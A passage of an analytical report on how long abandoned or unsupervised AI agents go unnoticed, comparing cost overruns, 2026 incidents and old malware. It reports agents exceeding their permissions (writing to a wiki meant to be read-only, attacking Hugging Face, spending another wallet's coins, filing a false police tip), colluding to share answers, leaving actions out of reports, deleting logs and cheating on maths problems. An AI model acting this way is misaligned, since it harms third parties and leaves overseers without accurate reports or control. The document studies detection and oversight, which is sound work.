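The comparison with servers is least reliable after someone restarts the agent. A dormant agent usually keeps its access to other systems. Nineteen percent of the agents that Arrakis examined had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their configuration. Seventy percent of all the agents, dormant or not, were connected to at least one service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage. A comatose server can hold credentials too, but an agent is built around its connections, so it gives someone else more to use.

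People outside the organisation could restart about a quarter of the dormant agents. Among all the agents in the study, 23 percent had a trigger without proper security, so dormant agents don't seem to be much worse protected than the rest. Arrakis gave no figure for how many agents outsiders had actually restarted, and the rate could be close to zero.

If someone restarts such an agent, it stops being dormant and becomes quiet or busy. It may run up model charges, change files or write to people, and each of these gives someone a new chance to notice it. But the restart also updates the agent's last-run date. Sorting a list by longest idle time is the clean-up method that works best for dormant agents, but it will now put this one near the bottom, among the agents in regular use. An administrator may well skip it there, even though restarted agents are the most urgent to deal with.

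Deleting an agent from the inventory may not solve the problem either. An opinion piece, Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, says an agent can disappear from a company's inventory months before its credentials leave the permissions list. The piece promotes Sprinto, which sells compliance software, and gives no counts. It suggests recording when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the second date is later, something is still using the agent's access.

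## Agents that spend money

A dormant agent incurs no charges, but a running agent incurs them for its host and its model, and somebody usually receives the bill. An idle server costs about the same amount every month, while an agent's cost depends on what it does. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with six agents built on OpenClaw and reports that a wake-up cost a few cents. At three cents each, OpenClaw's default of 48 checks a day would cost about $1.50 a day, or $45 a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the monthly cost of 100 coding agents at roughly $13,000 each, nearly 300 times as much.

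### What the payer sees

An agent's spending can expose it through the operator's bill, a provider's alert that spending has passed a set amount, or a declined card. Each works only if someone reads the bill or notice and asks what the money was for. An alert usually goes to whoever set it up, who may be the operator who left. A declined card soon stops the agent, so it may no longer be running by the time anyone asks about it.

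Billing alerts are also slow. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains that Amazon Web Services (AWS) updates its billing data up to 24 hours late and that its budget alerts rely on that data. AWS's activity log records a new server or a call to a model within minutes, so an alert based on actions would arrive up to a day earlier. That delay can cost an operator thousands of dollars, but it matters little for an agent that has run for months. Noticing that agent depends more on whether its charge looks odd next to the rest of the bill.

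One of InfoQ's cases is a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in model use in a day. Even an extra $45 a month would have stood out on an account that small, but it would be less than 0.1% of a $50,000 monthly bill.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, took three weeks to notice a much larger loss (METR, 2026). In March 2026 an attacker got an agent on a researcher's personal server to reveal the key to a model provider's service, then used about $600,000 of credit, or nearly $29,000 a day. The provider had given METR the credit for free, so there was no bill and no natural limit on spending. Staff were also used to heavy usage and frequent error messages. The attacker was directing the spending, so the agent was not abandoned, but the case shows that even very large usage can go unnoticed when nobody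 has to pay for it.

### The runaway bills of 2026

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to make an index of the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent first appeared on 9 May, asking the administrators to register it. According to InfoQ, the agent then rented five large servers and supporting services, and duplicated them all by repeatedly re-running its set-up template. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

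The amount and the one-day delay are plausible, but both come from one observer, Lan Tian, who is a DN42 member and not the operator. InfoQ's version relies on Lan Tian's account. On the first day, another member thought the agent's message read like a scam written by a person.

A second case comes from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises Mandiant's account of an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in charges. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the company was a global financial-services provider and that the loop began when a tool failed on a corrupted ledger entry. Neither account names the company or explains how staff caught the agent. The loop also disrupted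 live business transactions. If the company's billing data arrived as late as AWS's does, those disruptions are more likely than the bill to have alerted anyone within the hour.

The best-documented case also cost the least. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a first-hand post on OpenAI's forum, dev112 (2026) describes splitting an image and video job across ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a fixed-price subscription. One session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service instead, using a key from a file in the working folder. On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests, used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. Codex's own request log did not record these requests because the scripts ran as separate programs. dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard, but doesn't say how many days later. This is one person's account too, though it quotes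 a billing export and a transcript.

The evidence is weakest for the largest sum. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on 10 July a user asked Codex to check a product's interface. The agent started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model, used an estimated $78,000 of tokens and deleted most of its logs. The story appears to rest on that user's account, which became public in late September. Cross says the user had no spending caps or alerts, but does not say how long the spending went unnoticed.

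The figures are also hard to reconcile. Just 104 of the 826 tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens. At the average price dev112 paid, about $7.30 per million tokens, those tasks alone would have cost around $1.1 million, far more than $78,000. Providers charge much less for text that an agent sends repeatedly, which may explain the gap, but $78,000 is still only a rough estimate.

### Why the known cases mislead

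These cases became public because they were expensive. An agent that costs $1.50 a day adds $45 to a monthly bill, and hardly anyone writes a post about an unexplained charge that small. At that rate, it would take almost twelve years to cost as much as the DN42 agent did in one day.

Suppose operators abandon 1,000 agents. Ten of them spend $5,000 a day, and people notice those within two days. The other 990 spend $1.50 a day, and each month someone questions one in ten of their bills. If nothing else stops them, these cheaper agents go unnoticed for about ten months on average. The average for all 1,000 is then about 300 days, but someone who relied only on published stories about the expensive agents would estimate two days. An auditor's snapshot would overestimate the average because it includes too many long cases.

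The published cases also all had an operator who was still around. In the DN42 case, the person who received the charge had started the agent, so nobody had to trace it. If the buyer with the invoice agent had left her company, an accounts clerk would see a line for model usage and have to find out which team it belonged to. Operators who are still around therefore probably notice a cost sooner than an organisation realises that nobody is in charge of an agent.

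Some loops cost little and attract much less attention. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop, and getting the behaviour right took several days of revised instructions. In OpenLife, a five-minute interval between wake-ups woke one agent dozens of times a night, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. At a few cents each, those wake-ups cost perhaps a dollar or two a night. The researchers in both projects were watching closely. If the operators had gone, the costs would not have drawn anyone's attention.

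### The silent end

An agent whose bills nobody questions may still stop unnoticed when its prepaid credit runs out. Automatic top-ups from a card keep it running longer, but they fail when the card expires unless the bank passes the new card's details to the provider. A model's retirement stops an agent only if the agent's program can't switch to another model.

Access keys can also expire. The DN42 agent told the network's administrators that its AWS key would expire the following week. An expired key would have prevented it from renting more servers, but the servers already running would have kept running and adding to the bill. An agent that stops without anyone noticing can therefore leave idle servers behind.

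An abandoned agent can run out of money before anyone notices it. Suppose an operator buys $200 of credit, turns off automatic top-ups and then disappears. The agent spends $1.50 a day, so the credit lasts about 133 days. The company receives a monthly statement of usage, and each time there is a one-in-ten chance that someone questions it and finds the agent. Four statements arrive before the credit runs out, so the chance that the agent stops before anyone notices it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A fifth statement will show the last few days of spending, but by then the agent will have stopped.

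The result depends on how fast the agent spends:

| Spending per day | Days until the credit ends | Statements before then | Stop before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 365 (unused credit expires) | 12 | 28% |
| $1.50 | 133 | 4 | 66% |
| $5 | 40 | 1 | 90% |
| $15 | 13 | 0 | 100% |

With a fixed amount of credit, an agent that spends faster is less likely to be noticed, because it stops before many statements arrive. Faster spending usually makes notice more likely, but only when the agent can keep drawing money. A $15-a-day agent with no limit would cost about $450 a month, which might well prompt questions.

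Automatic top-ups change the result more than anything in the table. Agents run for much longer, but if the card has two years left, 24 statements arrive and only 8 percent of agents are still unnoticed when it expires.

This calculation assumes that every statement has the same chance of being questioned, which makes detection look more likely than it is. Someone who paid a $45 charge in March without asking about it will probably pay it again in April. At the other extreme, if one company in ten checked every statement carefully and the other nine never checked, 90 percent of agents would end unnoticed, whether they ran for four months or two years. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, which for long-running agents means anywhere from 8 to 90 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how often the same people overlook the same small charge month after month.

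Running out of money doesn't always stop an agent's work. dev112 says Codex hit its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts that used the paid key. By the post's line numbers, the limit message comes after the scripts, at the end of the transcript, so the limit may not have prompted them. Either way, the agent had access to a second source of money. The scripts could also use Google's models, and dev112 received charges from both companies. An abandoned agent that has run out of its own credit could likewise keep working if its host holds someone else's working key.

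### Whether an agent could pay its own way

An agent that earned $45 a month could cover its costs at $1.50 a day and avoid this kind of silent end. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues directly tested whether agents can support themselves. They gave the agents a fixed monthly budget, treated running out of it as death, and assigned them no task beyond keeping themselves going. Over about twelve weeks, to mid-June 2026, the project recorded what the researchers call "a first self-earned external income", after many failed attempts. Bulk posting drew little response, the agents ran into blocks when they tried to make money, and login failures increased as budgets fell. When the researchers mapped the first agent's memory, one of its main themes was "Monetization Dead Ends".

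An agent that has earned its first income is still far from earning a steady one. A $5 sale would keep an agent that costs $1.50 a day running for about three days. The agents also had advantages that an abandoned one would lack. The researchers opened accounts for them and repaired failures, and they say that an agent cannot yet obtain an identity or a wallet on its own. They had also removed OpenClaw's default instructions that discourage self-preservation. The study is a proof of concept with six agents and no control group, but it suggests that few ordinary agents would cover their own costs after their operators left.

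Spending less is a more realistic way for an agent to last longer. The researchers eventually let the agents choose how often to wake up. An agent that woke every four hours, at three cents a time, would spend 18 cents a day. Two hundred dollars would then last about three years, if the provider's credit didn't expire first. A tight budget could also make the agent harder to notice, because the payer would be less likely to question a bill of about $5 a month.

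Billing is less likely to draw attention to an abandoned agent that pays from its own cryptocurrency wallet, because there is no card to expire, no bank to decline a payment and no accounts department to ask about a charge. Agents like Hu and Fangting's may stop only temporarily when they run out of money, since anyone can revive them by refilling the wallet. People who buy the tokens of Spore.fun's agents help fund them without taking any responsibility for them.

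The payments are visible because a blockchain is a public ledger, but a reader who sees an address and an amount cannot tell whether a person is still running the agent. An agent that uses a commercial model or a rented server also depends on the provider, which has to accept payment from the agent's wallet and can close the account.

### Spending caps and expiry dates

Operators can limit in advance how long an abandoned agent runs by capping its spending or its lifetime. A spending cap works only if it stops the agent. dev112 had set a $600 monthly limit with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, but the July total still reached $812.47 after three automatic top-ups during the incident. The limit seems to have sent warnings without blocking anything. Such warnings are of little use for an abandoned agent if they go to the operator who left.

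Churchill argues that the program should check the remaining budget before each paid call and refuse any call that would exceed it. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive types of server in the accounts that agents use. Blocking them would probably have prevented the DN42 bill, but it would not affect an agent that costs $1.50 a day.

Monthly caps have the same weakness. A cap of $50 a month never stops an agent that costs $45 a month, because the count starts again each month. A lifetime cap of $200 on total spending would stop that agent after 133 days, even if the card would have paid for years more.

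An expiry date is simpler because it doesn't depend on how much the agent spends. With a 90-day lease like those CERN uses for virtual machines, an abandoned agent can run for at most 90 days. Short-lived access keys have a similar effect if nothing renews them automatically.

The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so an agent could delete a line telling it to stop after 90 days. A limit enforced by the host or the model provider is safer, but it covers only that provider's service. dev112 found this when one session ran up charges with two companies.

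Limits like these also reduce the number of abandoned agents that anyone notices. With a 90-day expiry and a one-in-ten chance that someone notices the agent on each monthly statement, 73 percent of agents stop before anyone notices them, compared with 8 percent when a card pays for two years. A company with strict limits might therefore find very few abandoned agents, even if its staff abandon as many as staff elsewhere.

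## Agents that send messages and leave public traces

People may find an abandoned agent through what it writes, even if it spends too little to stand out on a bill. The invoice agent, for example, emails suppliers, which an idle server would not do. People may find an agent quickly if it writes to hundreds of them, because only one has to ask who is in charge of it.

Suppose the invoice agent writes to 40 suppliers, each with its own clerk, and each clerk has a 1 percent chance per month of asking who is responsible for the agent. The notice rate, or the chance that at least one clerk asks in a given month, is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent, and the average wait is about three months. If spam filters catch everything the agent sends to 36 of the suppliers, only four clerks read its messages. The notice rate falls to about 4 percent and the average wait rises to 25 months. If all 40 suppliers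 use one bookkeeping firm, where a single clerk reads everything, the rate is 1 percent and the average wait is more than eight years.

The agent sends the same number of emails in all three cases. With n separate readers who each have a chance p of asking, the notice rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so extra messages raise the rate only if they reach new people or make an existing reader more suspicious. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how often readers ask. In these incidents, agents wrote to strangers or left public traces without their operators' approval, and the dates when people found out are known, but the agents were not abandoned.

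### The DseWiki case

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that any visitor can edit. It is about 25 years old and hardly anyone uses it. In May and June 2026, AI agents filled it with thousands of messages to one another. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three other researchers found the messages and published them on a site called Collusion Wiki. They believe the agents belonged to OpenAI, which was training or testing them on answering timed questions using the web. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers.

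These agents had an operator, so nobody could notice them in the sense used so far. The nearest equivalent is when someone realized that AI agents were writing to the site and that their operator hadn't intended this.

| Stage | What happened in 2026 | Days since 24 May |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | On 24 May the agents make their first successful posts, which are lists of links | 0 |
| Someone sees it | On 2 June a moderator removes posts as spam | 9 |
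| The operator apparently recognises it | Around 21 June visits begin from internet addresses that belong to OpenAI | 28 |
| The agents stop | On 22 June the posts end, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July | 29 |
| Outsiders recognise it and trace the operator | In late August Von Arx and colleagues find the posts | about 95 |
| The public learns of it | On 4 September the researchers publish | 103 |

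The moderator saw far more of the agents' writing than any other outsider at the time. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, tens of hours in all, according to Business Today (2026). Over one five-day period, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, which would have left a backlog of about 1,500 pages. The clean-up continued for five weeks after the agents stopped. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links, and the moderator restored it nine times, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*.

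About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The moderator may well have wondered about this, but programs have been posting unwanted links on old wikis for decades. Deleting the pages was a sensible response to spam and didn't require finding out who had posted them. The moderator first saw the pages 19 days before the first visits from OpenAI and about twelve weeks before the outside researchers understood what they were.

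#### When OpenAI found out

The date of 21 June is an inference from the wiki's public server logs. Von Arx and colleagues found 13 IP addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI whose browsing looked human, and 42 others that behaved similarly. The agents' posts stopped the day after the first of these visits. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened, which is the most natural explanation, but the agents' task could also have ended on its own that day.

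Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September, cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". That could mean 21 June, eleven weeks earlier, or a date in August. In a later public statement, OpenAI did not say when it had found out (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

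How to classify the case depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of the problem. If they knew by 21 June, they recognised it after four weeks and ended it. If they learned in August, the agents stopped before anyone had understood what they were, which is close to a silent end. The visits make the earlier date much more likely.

#### Where the accounts differ

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, which leaves out both the moderator and the visits from OpenAI. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 472* (2026), dates the incident to mid-June, when the heavy posting began. The successful posts span less than six weeks, from 24 May to 2 July, though other reports say the incident lasted two months. The two-month figure may count from 11 May, when the agents tried to edit a different wiki. Gulf News gives 11 May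 as the date when activity on DseWiki itself changed.

The number of edits also varies, from "more than 15,000" in the Reuters story to about 17,000 on Collusion Wiki, but this doesn't affect the delay. Depending on the stage chosen, a researcher who entered this incident in a database could defend a delay of 9, 28 or about 95 days, and a reader who saw only the number wouldn't know which stage it referred to.

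### How outsiders recognised the agents

Von Arx and colleagues searched for agents because of another incident, a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They asked a language model to list the kinds of website where agents might be able to post and then checked each kind, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). So the 95 days depend heavily on when somebody decided to search. The posts would have been just as easy to find in June, and without the attack on Hugging Face they might still be unread. The idle servers that owners removed only after seeing the audit data also went unnoticed until somebody checked.

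Once the researchers were looking, they found plenty of evidence about who was making the edits. The edits came faster than people can type, the editors called themselves agents, and 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages usually visited the page within minutes of an edit.

These clues came from thousands of agents working for one large company. A hobbyist's abandoned agent would be harder to identify. It might post once a day from a single rented machine, whose address would lead to a hosting company with many customers, and it would probably use an ordinary name. A reader might suspect that the posts were automated but would struggle to identify the operator or discover that the operator had gone.

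Other people found more sites within days. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, had his own agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the published data, and was sharing new sites within a few hours. An online group he belongs to claims at least 14 sites. Von Arx and colleagues added 10 to their own report, and Nolan put the total at 12 or more in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Most finds consist of a handful of posts, much of the material is unconfirmed, and the volunteers have not traced most of the sites to any company. When two groups search independently, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many sites neither has found.

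One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. The agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, and outsiders identified them in early September. The agents also requested a news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and their queries appeared in a public log of visits to the page. In both places the evidence was available for weeks or months, but only a researcher who already knew the pattern recognised it.

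### The same website with and without readers

Wikipedia allows a closer comparison, because agents wrote both to pages that people read and to pages that hardly anyone reads. Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, ran an agent that researched and wrote new Wikipedia articles, and its user page disclosed that it used AI. Volunteer editors accepted some of its changes at first. Around 6 March 2026, an editor flagged one article as probably written by a language model, and an administrator later blocked the agent, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. The editors had reason to ask about the account because they knew what machine-written text looks like and had a rule that automated accounts need approval.

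The other edits were discovered much later. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, started investigating after other organisations reported unauthorised agents. It found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, and published its findings on 5 October in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). Almost all of the edits were in "sandbox" areas, where people practise editing and which ordinary readers don't see.

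The foundation also found that the agents had made millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. The people running the service certainly saw the outage, but the public explanation came more than four months later. Even then, the foundation complained that it was hard to work out who was responsible. Heavy bot traffic is normal on its sites. In 2025 it reported that bots accounted for 65 percent of its most resource-consuming traffic.

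The two cases also differ in that Jacobs's agent had a single account with a history that editors could read, and it disclosed that it used AI. Still, the same volunteer community patrols both kinds of page, and it caught the agent that was writing articles, which suggests that where an agent writes matters a good deal. An abandoned agent that publishes under its own name in a busy place where an editor checks new work probably won't last long. One that writes to test pages or old forums might last for years.

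### Delays in five incidents

The dates in the table come from the companies, the police and the researchers who reported each incident. If the operator and an outsider recognised an incident at different times, the table gives both dates.

| Incident | Date of the act | When someone recognised it | Delay | Who recognised it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on DseWiki | From 24 May | Around 21 June | 28 days | OpenAI staff, judging by their visits to the site |
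| | | Late August | about 95 days | Outside researchers who were searching for agents |
| Edits to a school chemistry wiki | May to July | Early September | 3 to 4 months from the first edit | Outside researchers, after the DseWiki report |
| Spending from another user's test wallet | 26 June | 25 September | 91 days | OpenAI, in a review of older models' activity |
| Attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 19 July | about a week or less | Hugging Face, from its own security monitoring |
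| | | 19 July | 8 days | OpenAI, which tied the attack to its own models |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic, in a review of its test records |

Of the victims, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had the most reason to look for the agents and noticed them soonest. The attack on it began on 11 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the agents itself and credited its own AI system with an integral part in this, Scientific American reported. It recognised early on that it was dealing with autonomous agents but did not know which language model they used. OpenAI established that the agents were its own only after an investigation.

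Here, recognising the agents and tracing their operator were clearly separate steps. To identify the operator, Hugging Face needed a company to check its records and come forward. If the agents had been running on a rented machine for someone who had lost interest months before, Hugging Face could have blocked them just as fast but might never have learned whose they were.

According to the timeline on Collusion Wiki, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity before the attack. OpenAI's security specialists correctly traced it to evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and decided that they didn't need to stop the run. They missed that the activity was more than an evaluation should produce. An administrator who finds an abandoned agent could make the same mistake by looking up its name, seeing that it belongs to the purchasing department and closing the ticket.

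#### The wallet

In the wallet case, OpenAI had asked a research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. On 26 June, the model paid for part of the work from someone else's wallet, using coins with no real value on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 25 September. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI was reviewing the activity of older models at the time.

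Someone could have noticed the spending earlier on the blockchain, which recorded the payment publicly at once, but the wallet's owner had little reason to check a balance that was worth nothing. The model's final report to the person who had set the task could also have revealed the spending, but the model left it out. An operator who reads only an agent's summaries can therefore miss what it did, even while fully in charge of it. The complete record of the model's actions contained the details, but nobody at OpenAI examined that part of the record for three months.

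#### The police tip

Anthropic had told one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and on 18 July the model filled in the form for tips with a made-up sighting. The site's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. (PhillyVoice gives 8 October, the day on which the two sides met.)

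The police had not known about the tip before then. They searched the site's records and found it marked as spam, as reported by Anderson (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. It had been in their files for 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Their criticism of Anthropic was reasonable, but the spam filter also contributed to the delay. It spared detectives a false lead, but they were also the only people outside Anthropic who might have asked where the tip came from.

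A detective might not have asked about the tip, because it was short and plausible and the model had left the optional name and contact boxes blank. A police force that invites anonymous tips probably receives many like it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in PhillyVoice that any public online form could now be receiving submissions written by AI. If so, the people who process those forms will regularly see agents' work without being able to tell it from other submissions.

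#### What the delays depend on

Who received the trace explains the order of the table better than the number of messages does. The agents on DseWiki made thousands of edits, and outsiders took about three months to recognise them. The police tip was a single message, and Anthropic took 72 days to find it. Hugging Face had staff and software to detect intruders. The wiki had a volunteer looking for spam, the police site had a spam filter, and the test wallet probably had nobody watching it.

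Five incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not a random selection. Companies chose to disclose some of them, and researchers found others because the agents had left public evidence with recognisable names. OpenAI cautions that its disclosures don't indicate how often its models misbehave (The Paypers, *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, 2026). The table also omits any acts that nobody has found, and by mid-October none of the acts listed was old enough to show a delay of much more than five months.

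### Writing to people, and calling for help

An email goes to a named recipient, who usually at least glances at it, while text an agent writes on a wiki is seen only by people who happen to visit the page. ColonistOne, an AI agent, sent roughly 2,000 emails, which drew both conversations and doubts. If each went to a different person and one recipient in 1,000 would ask who was responsible for the sender, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least one did. If only one in 10,000 would ask, the chance would be 18 percent.

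People can respond to an abandoned agent without recognizing that it is abandoned. Someone who starts a conversation with an agent may know exactly what it is, but a useful conversation gives them little reason to ask whether anyone is still in charge of it. Someone who doubts an email will usually delete it. The DN42 member doubted the agent's message but took it for a human scam. After either kind of response, the person may consider the matter settled.

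An agent might also report its operator's absence itself. On 2 October 2026, a user of the social network X who posts as "Grok's Therapist" described such a case. The user, who had been ill for some days, went to bed without telling the two OpenClaw agents running on their laptop. At about 11 p.m. one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user. Over the next six hours each sent the user more than 60 messages. They searched the laptop for contact details, found the home address and tried to reach the emergency services, but had no way to place a call. The user has since given them one, according to NDTV (2026).

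This account and the screenshots supporting it come from the same person, and it has not been independently checked. If it is accurate, it describes something an idle server can't do. Agents that behaved this way would have a much higher notice rate, and an owner's death could come to light within a day.

However, all the messages that got through went to the user, who was asleep, and in six hours the agents didn't manage to reach anyone else. Agents that try to reach other people may also be rare. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues watched mostly came back to their owners for instructions. If the owner has gone, an agent like that will send its question to a mailbox that nobody opens, and then probably wait. The agents also knew that the user was ill, which may have alarmed them. If a hobbyist just checks in less and less often, no particular night would alarm an agent.

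An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a clear warning can fail for the same reason. Clark describes how researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents refused to take part, and several reported the cheating through a feedback channel the organisers had provided. Nobody monitored the channel during the experiment, so the reports changed nothing. The reports were accurate and went to the right address, which can't be expected of most abandoned agents.

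### When there is no operator to check the logs

In three of the five incidents, the operator was the first to recognise what had happened. OpenAI found the wallet spending and Anthropic found the police tip, each by reviewing records that only it held. OpenAI was also apparently the first to understand the posts on DseWiki. An abandoned agent has no operator to recognise what it has done.

| Incident | Delay with the operator's checks | Delay without them |
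|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 28 days | about 95 days |
| Test wallet | 91 days | Nobody else is known to have noticed |
| Police tip | 72 days | The police had not noticed after 81 days |
| Hugging Face | about a week | about a week |
| School chemistry wiki | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |

Excluding discoveries by the operators lengthens three of the delays and leaves two of them with no discovery on record. The DseWiki figure probably also understates how long an abandoned agent would go unnoticed. The attack that prompted the outside search became public because its victim could detect it, and an abandoned agent may never have such a victim.

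Abandoned agents may be noticed sooner than this suggests. The tip and the wallet payment were single acts, so there was only one chance to catch each of them. The invoice agent writes repeatedly to people who may eventually need an answer it can't give, such as whether the company will accept a higher price. A supplier who is owed money also has a much stronger reason to find a responsible person than police have to follow up an anonymous tip.

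The company that provides the model might also notice an abandoned agent in place of its missing operator. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts (records of what its models wrote and did) and found four incidents in which a model had reached the open internet during tests. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, so a provider can evidently find rare events when it decides to search. PhillyVoice notes that several of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October took place during ordinary use of Claude Haiku 4.5, so a provider can also find them outside tests.

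But these searches look for misbehaviour. An abandoned agent that sends correct queries about real invoices gives a provider nothing to flag, and a transcript of its work looks the same whether or not the buyer still works at the company. A provider could look instead for agents that have had no human instruction for months, but many well-run automated systems would match too. An agent that runs an open model on its own machine leaves no transcripts with a provider.

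That leaves the people who receive the messages, and their simplest option is to ask the agent who runs it. Wikipedia's editors did this with Jacobs's agent, which answered their questions about its operator and admitted that it hadn't applied for approval. The invoice agent could also truthfully name the buyer who set it up, but a supplier's clerk would have no reason to suspect that the buyer had left.

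## Evidence from malware, intruders and forgotten credentials

Old malware shows how long a program can keep acting after the people in charge of it have gone. Idle servers can't show this because they do no work, and the agents in the 2026 incidents can't because they still had operators. When criminals or spies abandon a network of infected computers, their program keeps running on other people's machines and checking for instructions. Researchers have counted the infected computers in some of these networks long after the operators lost control of them.

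### How researchers count abandoned malware

Remotely controlled malware has to contact its operators, so each infected machine regularly connects to a control server. Researchers who gain control of the server's address receive these connections instead, a method called sinkholing. Their server logs the time and source internet address of each connection.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, was hard to cut off from its operators. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to reach them, and the operators needed to own only one. An alliance of companies and researchers worked out how the worm generated the names and registered or blocked them in advance. This cut the operators off, apart from two slips in March 2009 that let them update some of the machines, and they eventually gave up on the worm. *Post-Mortem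 of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measures how fast the infection cleared in 62 countries, using logs of infected machines contacting the registered domains between February 2009 and September 2014.

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. One version, which security researchers link to the Chinese state-backed hacking group Mustang Panda, copies itself onto USB drives and contacts a single fixed internet address. The security company Sekoia took over that address for $7 in September 2023, according to *Unplugging PlugX*, by its researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024). Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, The Record reported. Over six months its server logged more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day.

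The two PlugX figures differ by a factor of about 26 because an internet address doesn't reliably identify one machine. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses. At the time of the Conficker study, a German customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. A machine in Germany could therefore appear in a six-month log as 180 different addresses. Counting addresses can also undercount machines, when a provider puts many customers behind one address. Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses seen in each hour, which misses machines that are switched off but distorts the trend much less. They left out India because address sharing was so common there.

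Senki's *PlugX Infections*, an undated guide for network administrators, gives a figure of about 9,000 devices running the same version, roughly a tenth of Sekoia's daily figure, and doesn't explain where the number comes from. The guide may have been written after a clean-up had begun.

### PlugX, a count without a duration

Sekoia's daily count has the same limitation as the server audits, because nobody knows how many machines become infected each month. The malware was compiled in July 2020, so a machine infected then could have been running it for more than three years when Sekoia took over the address. But the worm still spreads by USB drive, and a machine infected last week looks the same in the log as one infected years ago.

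The PlugX clean-up gives a better idea of whether anyone had noticed. The Justice Department said that owners of computers still infected with the malware were "typically unaware of the infection", even though security companies had published reports about it. Under court warrants, the FBI used the malware's own deletion command to remove it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States by January 2025. According to the Justice Department, the FBI then informed the owners through their internet providers, so most owners did not know about the program until after it had been removed.

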